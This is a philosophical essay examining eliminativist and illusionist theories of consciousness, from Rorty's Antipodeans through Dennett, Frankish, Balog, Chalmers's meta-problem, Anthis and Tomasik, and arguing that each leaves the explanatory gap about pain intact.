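In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), Rorty imagined people on a distant planet who had never had the words he once thought we could give up. Visitors from Earth call them Antipodeans. They build houses and write poems as we do, but brain science was one of the first sciences they mastered, and they never developed the idea of a mind. When a child reaches for a hot stove, its mother cries out that the child will stimulate its C-fibres. Antipodeans who see an optical illusion name the bundle of neurons it sets off.

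The visitors want to know whether Antipodeans feel pain. Scientists connect an Antipodean's brain to a human's so that each can receive signals from the other's C-fibres. Whichever brain the signals come from, the human reports pain and the Antipodean reports C-fibre stimulation. The Antipodean does not quite understand the question of how the C-fibres feel, but says that having them stimulated is terrible.

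*After Metaphysics* quotes a similar remark by Wittgenstein, who says that people who could watch one another's nervous systems, and acted on what they saw, would not have our concept of pain, though they might have a related one.

By 1979 Rorty no longer wanted to say either that sensations are brain processes or that they don't exist. He called both views "merely awkward attempts" to express how we would naturally react to the Antipodeans, and thought philosophers should give up the idea of mind-body identity. He believed nothing important depends on whether the Antipodeans have sensations.

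The story shows that intelligent people might never have stated the puzzle in our words. But if it is terrible to have one's C-fibres stimulated, an Antipodean could still ask why, when so many other kinds of nerve activity are neutral or pleasant. Linking the stimulation to injury would explain why Antipodeans avoid it, but if the questioner were still puzzled, it would be hard to say how the question differed from ours.

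### Can a change of words remove a pain?

The name "eliminative materialism" comes from a critic, James Cornman. *On the Elimination of 'Sensations' and Sensations* (Cornman, 1968) defended Rorty against the charge of contradicting himself. People who spoke of "Zeus's thunderbolts" were referring to flashes of electricity, but it does not follow that Zeus ever threw a thunderbolt. In the same way, the word "sensation" could refer to brain processes, which exist, even if there are no sensations.

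Cornman then looked for an example that would justify denying that there are sensations, and found none that worked. People who called narwhal tusks "unicorn horns" made a mistake that anyone could expose by finding out which animal the tusks came from, but nobody has made a mistake like that about headaches. The term "Zeus's thunderbolt" applies to nothing because it implies a god who throws it, whereas someone who reports a headache need not be suggesting any hidden cause. Zeus himself was only part of an explanation, and people gave him up when they found a better one. People believe in headaches because they have them, not because headaches explain something. People dismiss the pink rats that drunkards see by saying that only an experience was there, and nobody can dismiss experiences in that way.

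Cornman and another American philosopher, Richard Bernstein, objected that new words would not eliminate the sensations. Suppose everyone agreed to say "my C-fibres are firing" instead of "I'm in pain". If they used the new phrase to complain about how bad it felt, they would still be talking about pain. Otherwise, they could no longer say something true that they can say now.

Rorty answered them in 1970. His defence depends on the claim that people have no awareness of their sensations independent of vocabulary, and so cannot check whether a new vocabulary has left something out. This is plausible in subtle cases. People who learn a wine taster's vocabulary may come to notice things they had missed, and it is not obvious what they were aware of before. The claim is much less plausible for a burn, because someone who has forgotten every word for pain after a stroke can still burn a hand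 and know that something is badly wrong.

### An identity theory or a falsehood

Lycan and Pappas (1972), in *What is eliminative materialism?*, argued that Rorty had no distinct position to defend. He wanted to deny that there are sensations without saying that everyone who had ever reported one held a belief that the evidence refutes, and they thought this was impossible.

They ask whether the word "sensation" implies that a sensation is not a brain process. If it does, and materialism is true, then there are no sensations, and everyone who has complained of toothache was wrong. If it does not, then on Rorty's view "sensation" refers to brain processes. Brain processes exist, so sensations exist and are brain processes, which is what the ordinary identity theory says.

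Lycan and Pappas also use Rorty's example of tables against him. Rorty says that it would be extremely inconvenient to stop talking about sensations. If tables differ from demons only because it would be inconvenient to stop talking about tables, then sensations are like tables, which Rorty accepts exist.

They consider one way out for him. Perhaps people who say they are in pain mean only that something hurts, and are right whatever the hurting consists of. Similarly, people who say there is a table in the kitchen are right whether tables are clouds of molecules or, as the philosopher George Berkeley thought, collections of ideas. But Smart had already said much the same, and if something hurts, then there are sensations in the ordinary sense.

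This is a strong objection to using Rorty's theory against the explanatory gap. If the theory is really an identity theory, people can still ask how a brain process could hurt. If it instead denies that anything hurts, the question no longer arises, but the theory is very hard to believe.

Tümkaya thinks that Quine, Feyerabend and Rorty were giving advice about method, and that critics have misread them as compiling a list of what exists. On this reading, their advice was that when a science improves, researchers should be ready to revise or drop any psychological term, and should decide what exists only after they see how the new theory turns out. Quine and Rorty knew the difference between reduction and elimination, but thought it mattered little.

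William Ramsey, the main target of this criticism, argues in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't* (2021) that eliminativists have to deny that something exists. He distinguishes this from category dissolution, in which scientists drop a category because it is no use to them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, botanists have no use for the category of weeds, but gardens still have weeds in them. Paul Griffiths has argued that psychologists should drop the category of emotion for a similar reason, because it lumps together states as different as sudden fear and lasting jealousy.

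Tümkaya may be right about what Rorty and the others intended. The advice is sensible, but it does little to remove the explanatory gap. If neuroscientists found that "pain" covers several unrelated brain processes and stopped using the word, people could still ask why each of those processes hurts.

### What demons were for

The tribe believed in demons partly because demons seemed to explain why people fell ill. When doctors explained the illnesses in another way, nobody needed demons. Physicists gave up caloric for the same reason, but they still had to explain why a poker gets hot. Sensations seem more like the poker's heat than like caloric, because although pain explains some behaviour, it is also one of the things that people want explained.

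Rorty was aware of this. He says that scientists who drop things such as epicycles, the small circles astronomers once used to explain the planets' motions, discard only an explanation. He wanted to show that people can also discard a thing to be explained, and he chose demons because the witch-doctors claimed to see them. The example is fair, since visitors who know about hallucinations no longer have to explain where the blue demon came from. But they still have to explain why the witch-doctor seemed to see something blue.

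Eliminativists can reply that people do not just find sensations in themselves. In 1956 the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars suggested that people get their idea of the mind from a theory they inherit with their culture. Sellars thought the theory was broadly right, but any theory may be wrong. This is a good reason to doubt some beliefs about pain, such as the belief that nobody can be mistaken about it. But the explanatory gap would disappear only if people were wrong to believe that pain feels like anything. Illusionists accept this consequence, while Rorty tried to avoid it.

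Paul and Patricia Churchland, the best-known eliminativists since the 1980s, have mostly targeted beliefs and desires rather than sensations. In 1981 Paul Churchland argued that beliefs and desires may not exist. People explain one another's actions using principles, for example that someone who wants a drink and believes there is one in the fridge will tend to go to the fridge. He thinks these principles amount to a poor theory, which neuroscientists may replace. Beliefs are better candidates for elimination than pains, because it is more plausible that people posit beliefs to explain what others do. But even if he is right, the explanatory gap about pain remains, since a person with no beliefs or desires could presumably still have a headache. When the Churchlands discuss sensations, they usually compare them with light, which physicists explained rather than discarded.

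## Consciousness as an illusion or a vague word

The philosophers who compared sensations with demons in the 1960s hoped that people might stop using the word "sensation". Illusionists prefer a comparison with magic tricks. When a magician seems to saw a woman in half, the only thing to explain is why the audience thought the saw went through her. It never did, so nobody has to explain how she survived. Illusionists say that, in the same way, the only thing to explain is why people are convinced that a brain process has a felt quality, not how it could have one.

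Other writers think the difficulty comes from the word "consciousness", which, like "mountain" and "alive", people use without an exact rule for applying it. They think many questions about consciousness have no answer until people decide what they mean by the word. Illusionists make a different claim, that people are wrong about their own experiences.

### Two coffee tasters

Dennett's *Quining Qualia* (1988) prepared the way for illusionism. The title comes from a satirical dictionary that defines "to quine" as to deny resolutely that something real or significant exists. Dennett accepts that people have conscious experiences and that these have properties, but he argues that none of these properties are special in any of the four ways philosophers had claimed for qualia. Qualia were supposed to be ineffable, so nobody could fully describe them to anyone else; intrinsic, meaning that they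 did not consist in relations to other things; private, so no outside test could compare one person's with another's; and directly known to the person who had them.

He argues against direct knowledge of qualia with a thought experiment. You wake up one morning and the grass seems to have turned red and the sky yellow, because a surgeon tampered with your brain overnight. The surgeon could have swapped the signals in your optic nerve, which would change how grass looks to you. Or the surgeon could have altered only the links to your memory, so that grass looks as it always did but you misremember how it used to look. You would be equally astonished either way, and you could not tell by introspection which had happened. So you would not know directly whether your qualia had changed.

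Dennett's best-known example concerns two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who loved the coffee when they joined Maxwell House but no longer like it about six years later. Chase says that the coffee tastes the same as ever but he has become a more sophisticated drinker. Sanborn says that his standards haven't changed but something has gone wrong with his taste buds, so the coffee tastes different. Either man could be mistaken. If Chase cannot recognise a coffee in blind tastings a few minutes apart, nobody should trust his memory of how one tasted six years ago. Outsiders with test results might know better than he does whether the coffee still tastes the same to him.

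Tests may also fail to show how something tastes to a person. Dennett imagines that a surgeon rewires a man named Chase's taste buds so that sugar tastes salty, and that Chase adapts until he calls sugar sweet again. The old taste may have come back, or sugar may still taste salty to him and his memory of how it used to taste may have changed to match. Chase can't tell which. Dennett argues that a physiologist who knew every step between Chase's tongue and his report couldn't tell either, because nothing in the physiology shows at which step the taste occurs. He concludes that the idea of qualia is too confused to be worth saving.

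These stories make a persuasive case that people can be wrong about whether their experience has changed, since they have to compare it with a remembered one and memory can fail. They are less persuasive about a hand that is burning now, because the person can feel the pain without comparing it with anything. Dennett expected people to object that they at least know how their experience is at this moment. He replies that such knowledge is empty if nothing follows from it, and cites Wittgenstein's example of someone who says he knows how tall he is and lays his hand on top of his head to prove it. But something does follow from knowing that a burn hurts, for instance that it doesn't merely tickle, and anyone who knows this can ask why the brain process hurts.

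### Frankish's conjuring trick

Many materialists accept that people make mistakes about their experiences. They deny that felt qualities are private or impossible to describe, but hold that these qualities exist and are physical. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, calls this position weak illusionism. He defends strong illusionism, on which experiences have no phenomenal character.

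Frankish compares phenomenal character to psychokinesis, the alleged power to move objects by thought. Someone who hears of a case could add new forces to physics, try to explain it with a known force such as electromagnetism, or look for a trick. Dualists take the first approach to experience, and most materialists take the second. Frankish recommends looking for the trick. He thinks that if something seems to resist all physical explanation, and people can detect it only from one point of view, the simplest hypothesis is that it doesn't exist.

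On Frankish's account, the illusion arises in introspection. Seeing a ripe tomato puts the brain into a complicated state that carries information about the tomato and sets off associations, emotions and urges to act. Introspection leaves out most of this detail and represents the state as having a single, simple feel. Frankish calls the physical properties that produce this false impression "quasi-phenomenal". The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey illustrates how this might work with the Penrose triangle, a drawing of a solid figure that could not exist. Richard Gregory made an ungainly object that looks just like one from exactly the right angle. Humphrey thinks some brain states likewise seem impossible only in introspection.

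A conjuring trick needs an audience, so calling consciousness an illusion seems to require a conscious spectator inside the head. Frankish answers that no such spectator is needed. Once introspection has misrepresented a state, many simple systems can together react to it without any of them being conscious. He also has to say that introspection's own representations have no felt quality, since otherwise he would be explaining an illusory felt quality by a real one.

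Frankish doubts that materialists can stop at the weak view. Quasi-phenomenal properties only make people believe that their experiences have a feel. A materialist who wants more than that has to say what the feel is without calling it private, intrinsic or ineffable. The obvious answer is that it is the way pain hurts, and that this is identical to some property of the brain, even if nobody can see how. Frankish allows this answer to anyone content with an explanatory gap, but says that others may "prefer an explicable illusion to an inexplicable reality". He describes the choice fairly, but this preference is more a reason to hope that illusionism is true than to believe it.

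### Does seeming to hurt already hurt?

When a magician appears to saw a woman in half, the audience can be wrong because what they see differs from what happens in the box. Searle denies that people can be wrong in this way about their own experience. He wrote that "where consciousness is concerned the existence of the appearance is the reality", so a person who seems to themselves to be in pain is in pain. *Consciousness Semanticism* (Anthis, 2022) quotes Galen Strawson as calling eliminativism "the silliest claim ever made".

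Frankish replies that "seeming to be in pain" can mean having an inner state that feels just like pain, in which case it hurts. But it can also mean that the brain represents itself as being in a state with a painful feel, and that representation can be false, just as a faulty fuel gauge can show a full tank when the tank is empty. Frankish means the second, so Searle's remark does not show that Frankish contradicts himself.

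The reply is still hard to accept when applied to a burn. Nobody thinks the gauge's reading feels like anything, but a person with a burn will insist that the burn does. Frankish (2016), replying to his critics in *Not Disillusioned*, says that this insistence begs the question. Everyone agrees that conscious experience needs explaining, but they disagree about whether it includes phenomenal character or only the illusion of it. *Phenomenal Consciousness*, a later exchange with Frankish on a website about naturalism, defends the opposite view, that phenomenal qualities are real even if nobody yet understands how brain processes entail them.

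Frankish also argues that people who treat felt pain as a plain fact must claim a kind of access to it that rules out error. In his view, no causal process could give them such access. Even with it, they would need ordinary brain processes to think or talk about the pain, and these can go wrong, so their thoughts about it could still be mistaken. This is a good argument against infallible knowledge of one's own mind, but people can have excellent evidence without being infallible. Someone looking at her own hand could in principle be hallucinating, yet she still has very good reason to believe that she has a hand.

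Balog (2023) argues in *The Abolition of Phenomena* that people can know illusionism is false without science. Her argument depends on her view that an experience is part of the concept a person uses to think about it. When someone thinks "this" about their headache, the headache itself is part of the thought. An illusionist would have to think "I am aware of this, but it doesn't exist". Balog compares this with Descartes's point that nobody can be deluded about whether they are thinking. She grants that illusionism sounds consistent when someone states it in the language of brain science, but she replies that "water is not H2O" also sounds consistent, even though it means the same as "water is not water".

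An illusionist can accept that the thought contains something real, a brain state, and deny only that this state has a felt quality. Frankish adds that a representation is not about a thing just because it contains that thing. A representation containing iron filings would not therefore represent iron. To conclude that the headache has a felt quality, Balog must also assume that an experience is exactly as it appears, which is Searle's claim. Her argument is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who already rejects that claim.

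She also asks how people got the idea of a felt quality if nothing has ever had one, and this objection is harder to answer. People could put together the idea of a unicorn from horses and horns, but the idea of how red looks does not seem to have parts. Frankish suggests that people recognise a real brain state and combine this with a general theory that such states have simple inner qualities. Similarly, a believer at a séance who says "that kind of ectoplasm" is pointing at something, but not at ectoplasm. This may explain how people tell one supposed quality from another, but it does not explain how they got the general idea of an inner quality. Balog calls a related suggestion of Frankish's "little more than hand-waving".

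Balog also worries that illusionism undermines moral concern, since much of what seems wrong with cruelty is how it feels to the victim. Frankish (2024) agrees that philosophers should be cautious about promoting ethically troubling views, but points out that such views might still be true.

### An illusion that people cannot believe in

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. People who have measured the lines still see one as longer, but they easily believe that the two are equal. Frankish expects that learning illusionist theory would likewise not change how experiences seem. Kammerer (2018), in *Can you believe it?*, argues that the comparison is incomplete because people also find it extraordinarily hard to believe that consciousness is an illusion, even after hearing the arguments. Kammerer is an illusionist himself, but he argues that two of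 the most promising illusionist theories do not explain this reluctance.

According to Closer to Truth's *Kammerer’s Introspective Illusionism*, Kammerer explains the resistance to illusionism by saying that people think about inner experience with a naive theory of mind and treat introspection as a specially reliable source of knowledge. This could account for some of the resistance, since people ordinarily understand an illusion as a misleading experience, and an illusion of having experiences therefore sounds like nonsense. Realists can explain it more simply by saying that people cannot believe they lack felt pains because they have them. Both sides therefore expect the resistance, so it does little to decide between them. But illusionists do need to explain it, since they ask people to distrust a conviction stronger than most of the evidence against it.

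### Explaining why people report a gap

Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, gave the illusionists' task a more neutral form. His hard problem is to explain why brain processes come with experience, and his meta-problem is to explain why people think there is a hard problem. A solution to the meta-problem would explain why people say that experience can't be physical, that Mary learns something when she leaves her room, or that a zombie might lack experience. These are facts about what people say and judge, so the meta-problem is one of what Chalmers calls the easy problems, which scientists know in principle how to tackle. He thinks dualists have to solve it too. Chalmers is not an illusionist, though he has said he would be one if he were a materialist.

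The solution he finds most promising is that the brain has a simplified model of itself. When someone sees a tomato, it is useful for the brain to record that the person is seeing red, but not how millions of cells make this possible. The model therefore leaves out the mechanism and represents the person as being in direct contact with a simple quality, redness. A person whose brain had such a model would naturally say that redness was nothing like a brain process.

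If scientists confirmed an explanation of this kind, illusionists could use it in what philosophers call a debunking argument. Balog gives it as follows, after Chalmers:

1. There is a correct explanation of people's beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So people's beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

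People reason like this about flying saucers. If aircraft and bright planets account for every sighting, the sightings are no reason to believe in alien spacecraft. The conclusion is weaker than illusionism, because an unjustified belief may be true. But Frankish thinks it would then be reasonable to regard the belief as mistaken.

The argument is strongest against dualists who accept that physical events have only physical causes. If experience affects nothing in the brain, it would be a remarkable coincidence if people's beliefs about it were true. In *Response to Chalmers’ ‘The Meta-Problem of Consciousness’*, Papineau (2019) thinks this is a serious difficulty for dualism but no difficulty for ordinary materialism. Materialists can reject the first premise. If pain is a brain process, an explanation that cites the brain process cites pain, whatever words the scientist uses. Balog makes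 the same reply. Similarly, a physicist can explain why people believe there is water in a lake by describing how H2O reflects light into their eyes, without showing that the belief is false.

An illusionist can answer that the physicist's explanation includes the features people believe water has, since H2O really is clear and does flow. An explanation of what people say about pain, however, would describe what nerve cells do without mentioning how pain feels. The materialist therefore needs an independent reason to think that the feel of pain is a brain process, because otherwise the materialist's reply assumes what illusionists deny. Materialists do have such a reason, since pain seems to affect what people do.

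Balog's second reply uses her imaginary yogis, who recognise their own brain states directly although the states feel like nothing. The yogis would have concepts much like ours, but she thinks they would not be tempted to call those states non-physical. If so, an account that fits both the yogis and us cannot explain why we are tempted. This counts against theories that mention only direct recognition. It is less clear that it counts against the self-model theory, because an illusionist can say that our brains represent their states as having a simple quality and the yogis' brains do not. Balog would answer that nobody can spell out this difference without appealing to consciousness.

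Realists think something would remain to explain once scientists had explained all these reports, and illusionists think nothing would, as Frankish observes in a passage quoted in Closer to Truth's *Meta-Problem of Consciousness*. White (2021) argues in *The Hard Problem Isn’t Getting Any Easier* that the meta-problem will not settle this disagreement, because each of the main positions can give its own account of the reports and there is no way to tell which account is right. Papineau blames the puzzlement on dualist intuitions, and thinks that explaining those intuitions deals with it without anyone having to deny that consciousness exists. But not everyone who says that pain hurts and that they can't see why is mistaken about whether pain is physical. If consciousness exists, they are right that pain hurts, and explaining why they say so does not explain why it hurts.

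### Anthis's definition

Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, is sceptical of illusionism and points out that many problems about consciousness depend on technical terms, such as "qualia" and "phenomenal property", that philosophers define using one another. If these terms have no clear meaning, the illusionist's claim that experiences seem to have phenomenal properties is no better than the realist's claim that they do have them.

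Anthis, a researcher at the Sentience Institute, argues formally from vagueness that consciousness does not exist. He considers himself an illusionist, but he thinks the dispute over whether people have consciousness or only seem to have it depends on how they define the words. He separates two uses of "consciousness". A person with a headache can attend to it and use the word to mean just that experience, which Anthis calls consciousness-as-self-reference. He does not deny that this exists, and he thinks nobody makes the denial that Strawson attacked. A person who asks whether a virus or a computer program is conscious is asking whether it has a certain property. Anthis calls this consciousness-as-property and argues that it does not exist.

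He also defines existence. A property exists, on his definition, if and only if someone with all the relevant knowledge and power could sort the vast majority of things by whether, and how far, they have it. The argument, which uses a stricter version that covers all things, goes roughly like this:

1. People define consciousness with phrases such as "what it is like to be" something, and they ask questions such as "Is this computer program conscious?"
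2. The definitions are imprecise. Someone who knew every detail of the program still could not use them to decide whether it was conscious.
3. The questions imply precision, because people who ask them expect that there is a correct answer.
4. So the definitions do not fit the way people use the word.
5. A property exists only if someone with all the relevant knowledge and power could precisely sort everything by whether, and how far, it has the property.
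6. So consciousness does not exist.

Anthis uses a made-up word to show why it doesn't help to point inwards. He draws some shapes on a piece of paper, points to one and says "That is a baltad". Nobody can say which of the other shapes are baltads, and if he has no definition in mind, there is nothing to find out. The one baltad he pointed to exists without there being any general property of baltadness. He thinks people are in the same position when they point to their own experience and then ask whether a computer program has the same thing.

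But pointing at examples sometimes settles what else a word applies to. People pointed at lumps of metal and called them "gold" long before anyone knew about atomic numbers. If Kripke is right about such words, a prospector in 1700 who took iron pyrites for gold was already wrong, because the pyrites lacked the nature that those lumps shared. Anthis says that scientists could discover what was gold only after people had decided what gold is. In the baltad example, he stipulates that there is no hidden nature to find. Pains may have one, in which case pointing at a few of them could be enough to settle what else counts as pain. Or they may have several, which was the difficulty with Levine's aliens.

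In a footnote, Anthis describes how experiments could resolve some of the vagueness of "consciousness." He imagines that all adults share a certain brain circuit, and that when scientists switch it off, people report that everything is the same but no longer feels like anything. He also imagines an artificial intelligence that says there is something it is like to be it only when engineers install the same circuit. Anthis thinks such findings are extremely unlikely, but he admits that they would make his argument matter little in practice. So the argument's importance depends partly on what neuroscientists find, not only on how people have defined the word.

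Vague words can also name real things. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, yet there are bald men. Anthis considers this objection and accepts that wetness and brightness do not exist in his sense either. He says this does no harm, because nobody spends decades trying to discover whether a raincoat is really wet. But most people would conclude that his definition of existence is wrong. His definition also may not have this result. Someone who could sort the vast majority of things into bald and not bald would satisfy the version he gives first, even if some borderline cases remained. Anthis says that readers who reject his definition can take him to be arguing that consciousness is vaguer than people assume. This claim is much more plausible but also much less surprising.

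He is most sympathetic to the objection that his argument would also apply to "existence". In reply, he offers to say instead that the question of whether consciousness exists has no determinate answer, which he thinks would have the same practical consequences.

Anthis thinks it is incoherent to say that a program has a 10 per cent chance of being conscious until somebody has defined "conscious" precisely. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, calculate probabilities of this kind. Their method requires a discoverable relation between how a system works and what it experiences, so they exclude views that deny this, without claiming to have refuted them. For current language models, their illustrative results range from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending as much on which theories of consciousness a person favours as on how that person reads the evidence.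 Chandaria and colleagues treat the choice between theories as a matter of uncertainty, whereas Anthis would say that it is partly a choice of definition.

None of this removes the explanatory gap, because the gap does not depend on borderline cases. Someone who burns a hand can ask why this brain process hurts without knowing whether a virus or a program could feel anything. Anthis says that consciousness-as-self-reference poses no hard problem because it is simply a datum, but that datum is what people want to understand. He adds that a special position gives nobody special knowledge, since other people in a queue can work out what the person at the front sees and how happy they must be. But they can do this because they have seen things and been happy themselves, and someone who had never felt pain could not work out what a burn is like in the same way.

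### Stuff like that bright, loud thing

The writer Brian Tomasik reaches a similar view using lightning, Place's original example. In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, he suggests that people who knew nothing about electricity used "lightning" to mean "stuff like that bright, loud thing". He thinks "consciousness" similarly means stuff like whatever is producing one's own thoughts and feelings. In his view, scientists investigate what people were vaguely referring to and find an electric discharge in one case and various brain processes in the other.

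People then have to decide whether the word "lightning" covers a shock from a door handle or a computer simulation of a storm. Once someone knows what happens in each case, there is nothing further to discover, and they can choose what the word covers. Tomasik thinks the same is true of consciousness. Smart's topic-neutral reports left it unclear which likeness between experiences mattered, and Tomasik can answer that this is partly up to us.

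Many people will find that answer much easier to accept for door handles than for wasps. If a wasp in a trap is in agony, it seems to be in agony whatever anyone calls it. In another essay, *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014), Tomasik advises people who are asked whether insects feel pain to describe insects' nervous systems and behaviour instead of answering yes or no. He regards these facts as part of what people mean by "pain", not merely as signs of it. That is true if pain is nothing more than what a nervous system does. People who feel the explanatory gap deny this, so they will think that a complete description of the wasp, unlike one of the door handle, leaves their question open.

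Tomasik does not think it matters much whether people who share his view say they have reduced consciousness or eliminated it. He compares consciousness with *élan vital*, the special force some vitalists believed in. One could say that *élan vital* is just the set of properties that living things have, or drop the term as imprecise. Both choices describe the same world. Chalmers also calls the difference between reducing and eliminating consciousness terminological, and Quine said something similar about pain in 1960. This seems right for people who already agree that experience involves nothing beyond what the brain does. But it gives others no reason to agree, because anyone who thinks one description leaves out the feel of pain will think the other does too.

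Tomasik therefore rejects Strawson's charge that eliminativists deny the most certain thing there is. He claims that "consciousness" is a poor concept for describing what minds do, not that nothing is going on in them. He also replies to Searle that if "conscious" stands for whatever is really happening in a person, then it is trivially true that anyone who consciously thinks they are conscious is conscious, and this tells us nothing about what is happening. Similarly, a born-again Christian may have an overwhelming experience of God, and something is certainly happening, but it need not be what it seems. The comparison works well for theories about experience, such as the theory that it is non-physical, but less well for the claim that a burn hurts, which is not a theory about what underlies the burn.

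Tomasik tries to explain why consciousness feels harder to reduce than a car or a rock. Someone who knows her own house from inside and outside, but has only seen her neighbours' houses from the street, might wonder whether theirs look like anything from within, although they have the same structure as hers. Tomasik thinks that people who imagine zombies make the same mistake. On his view, what it is like to be in pain is just what it is to be a certain process, which differs from looking at that process from outside. Since nothing can fail to be itself, the process can't occur without the pain. He concedes that this may be "just linguistic trickery". But a stone and a liver are also themselves, so the argument seems to apply to them too. Tomasik is willing to say that everything has some trace of consciousness, and regards this as his usual view in more poetic words. The person with the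 burnt hand can still ask why being one process hurts so much more than being another.
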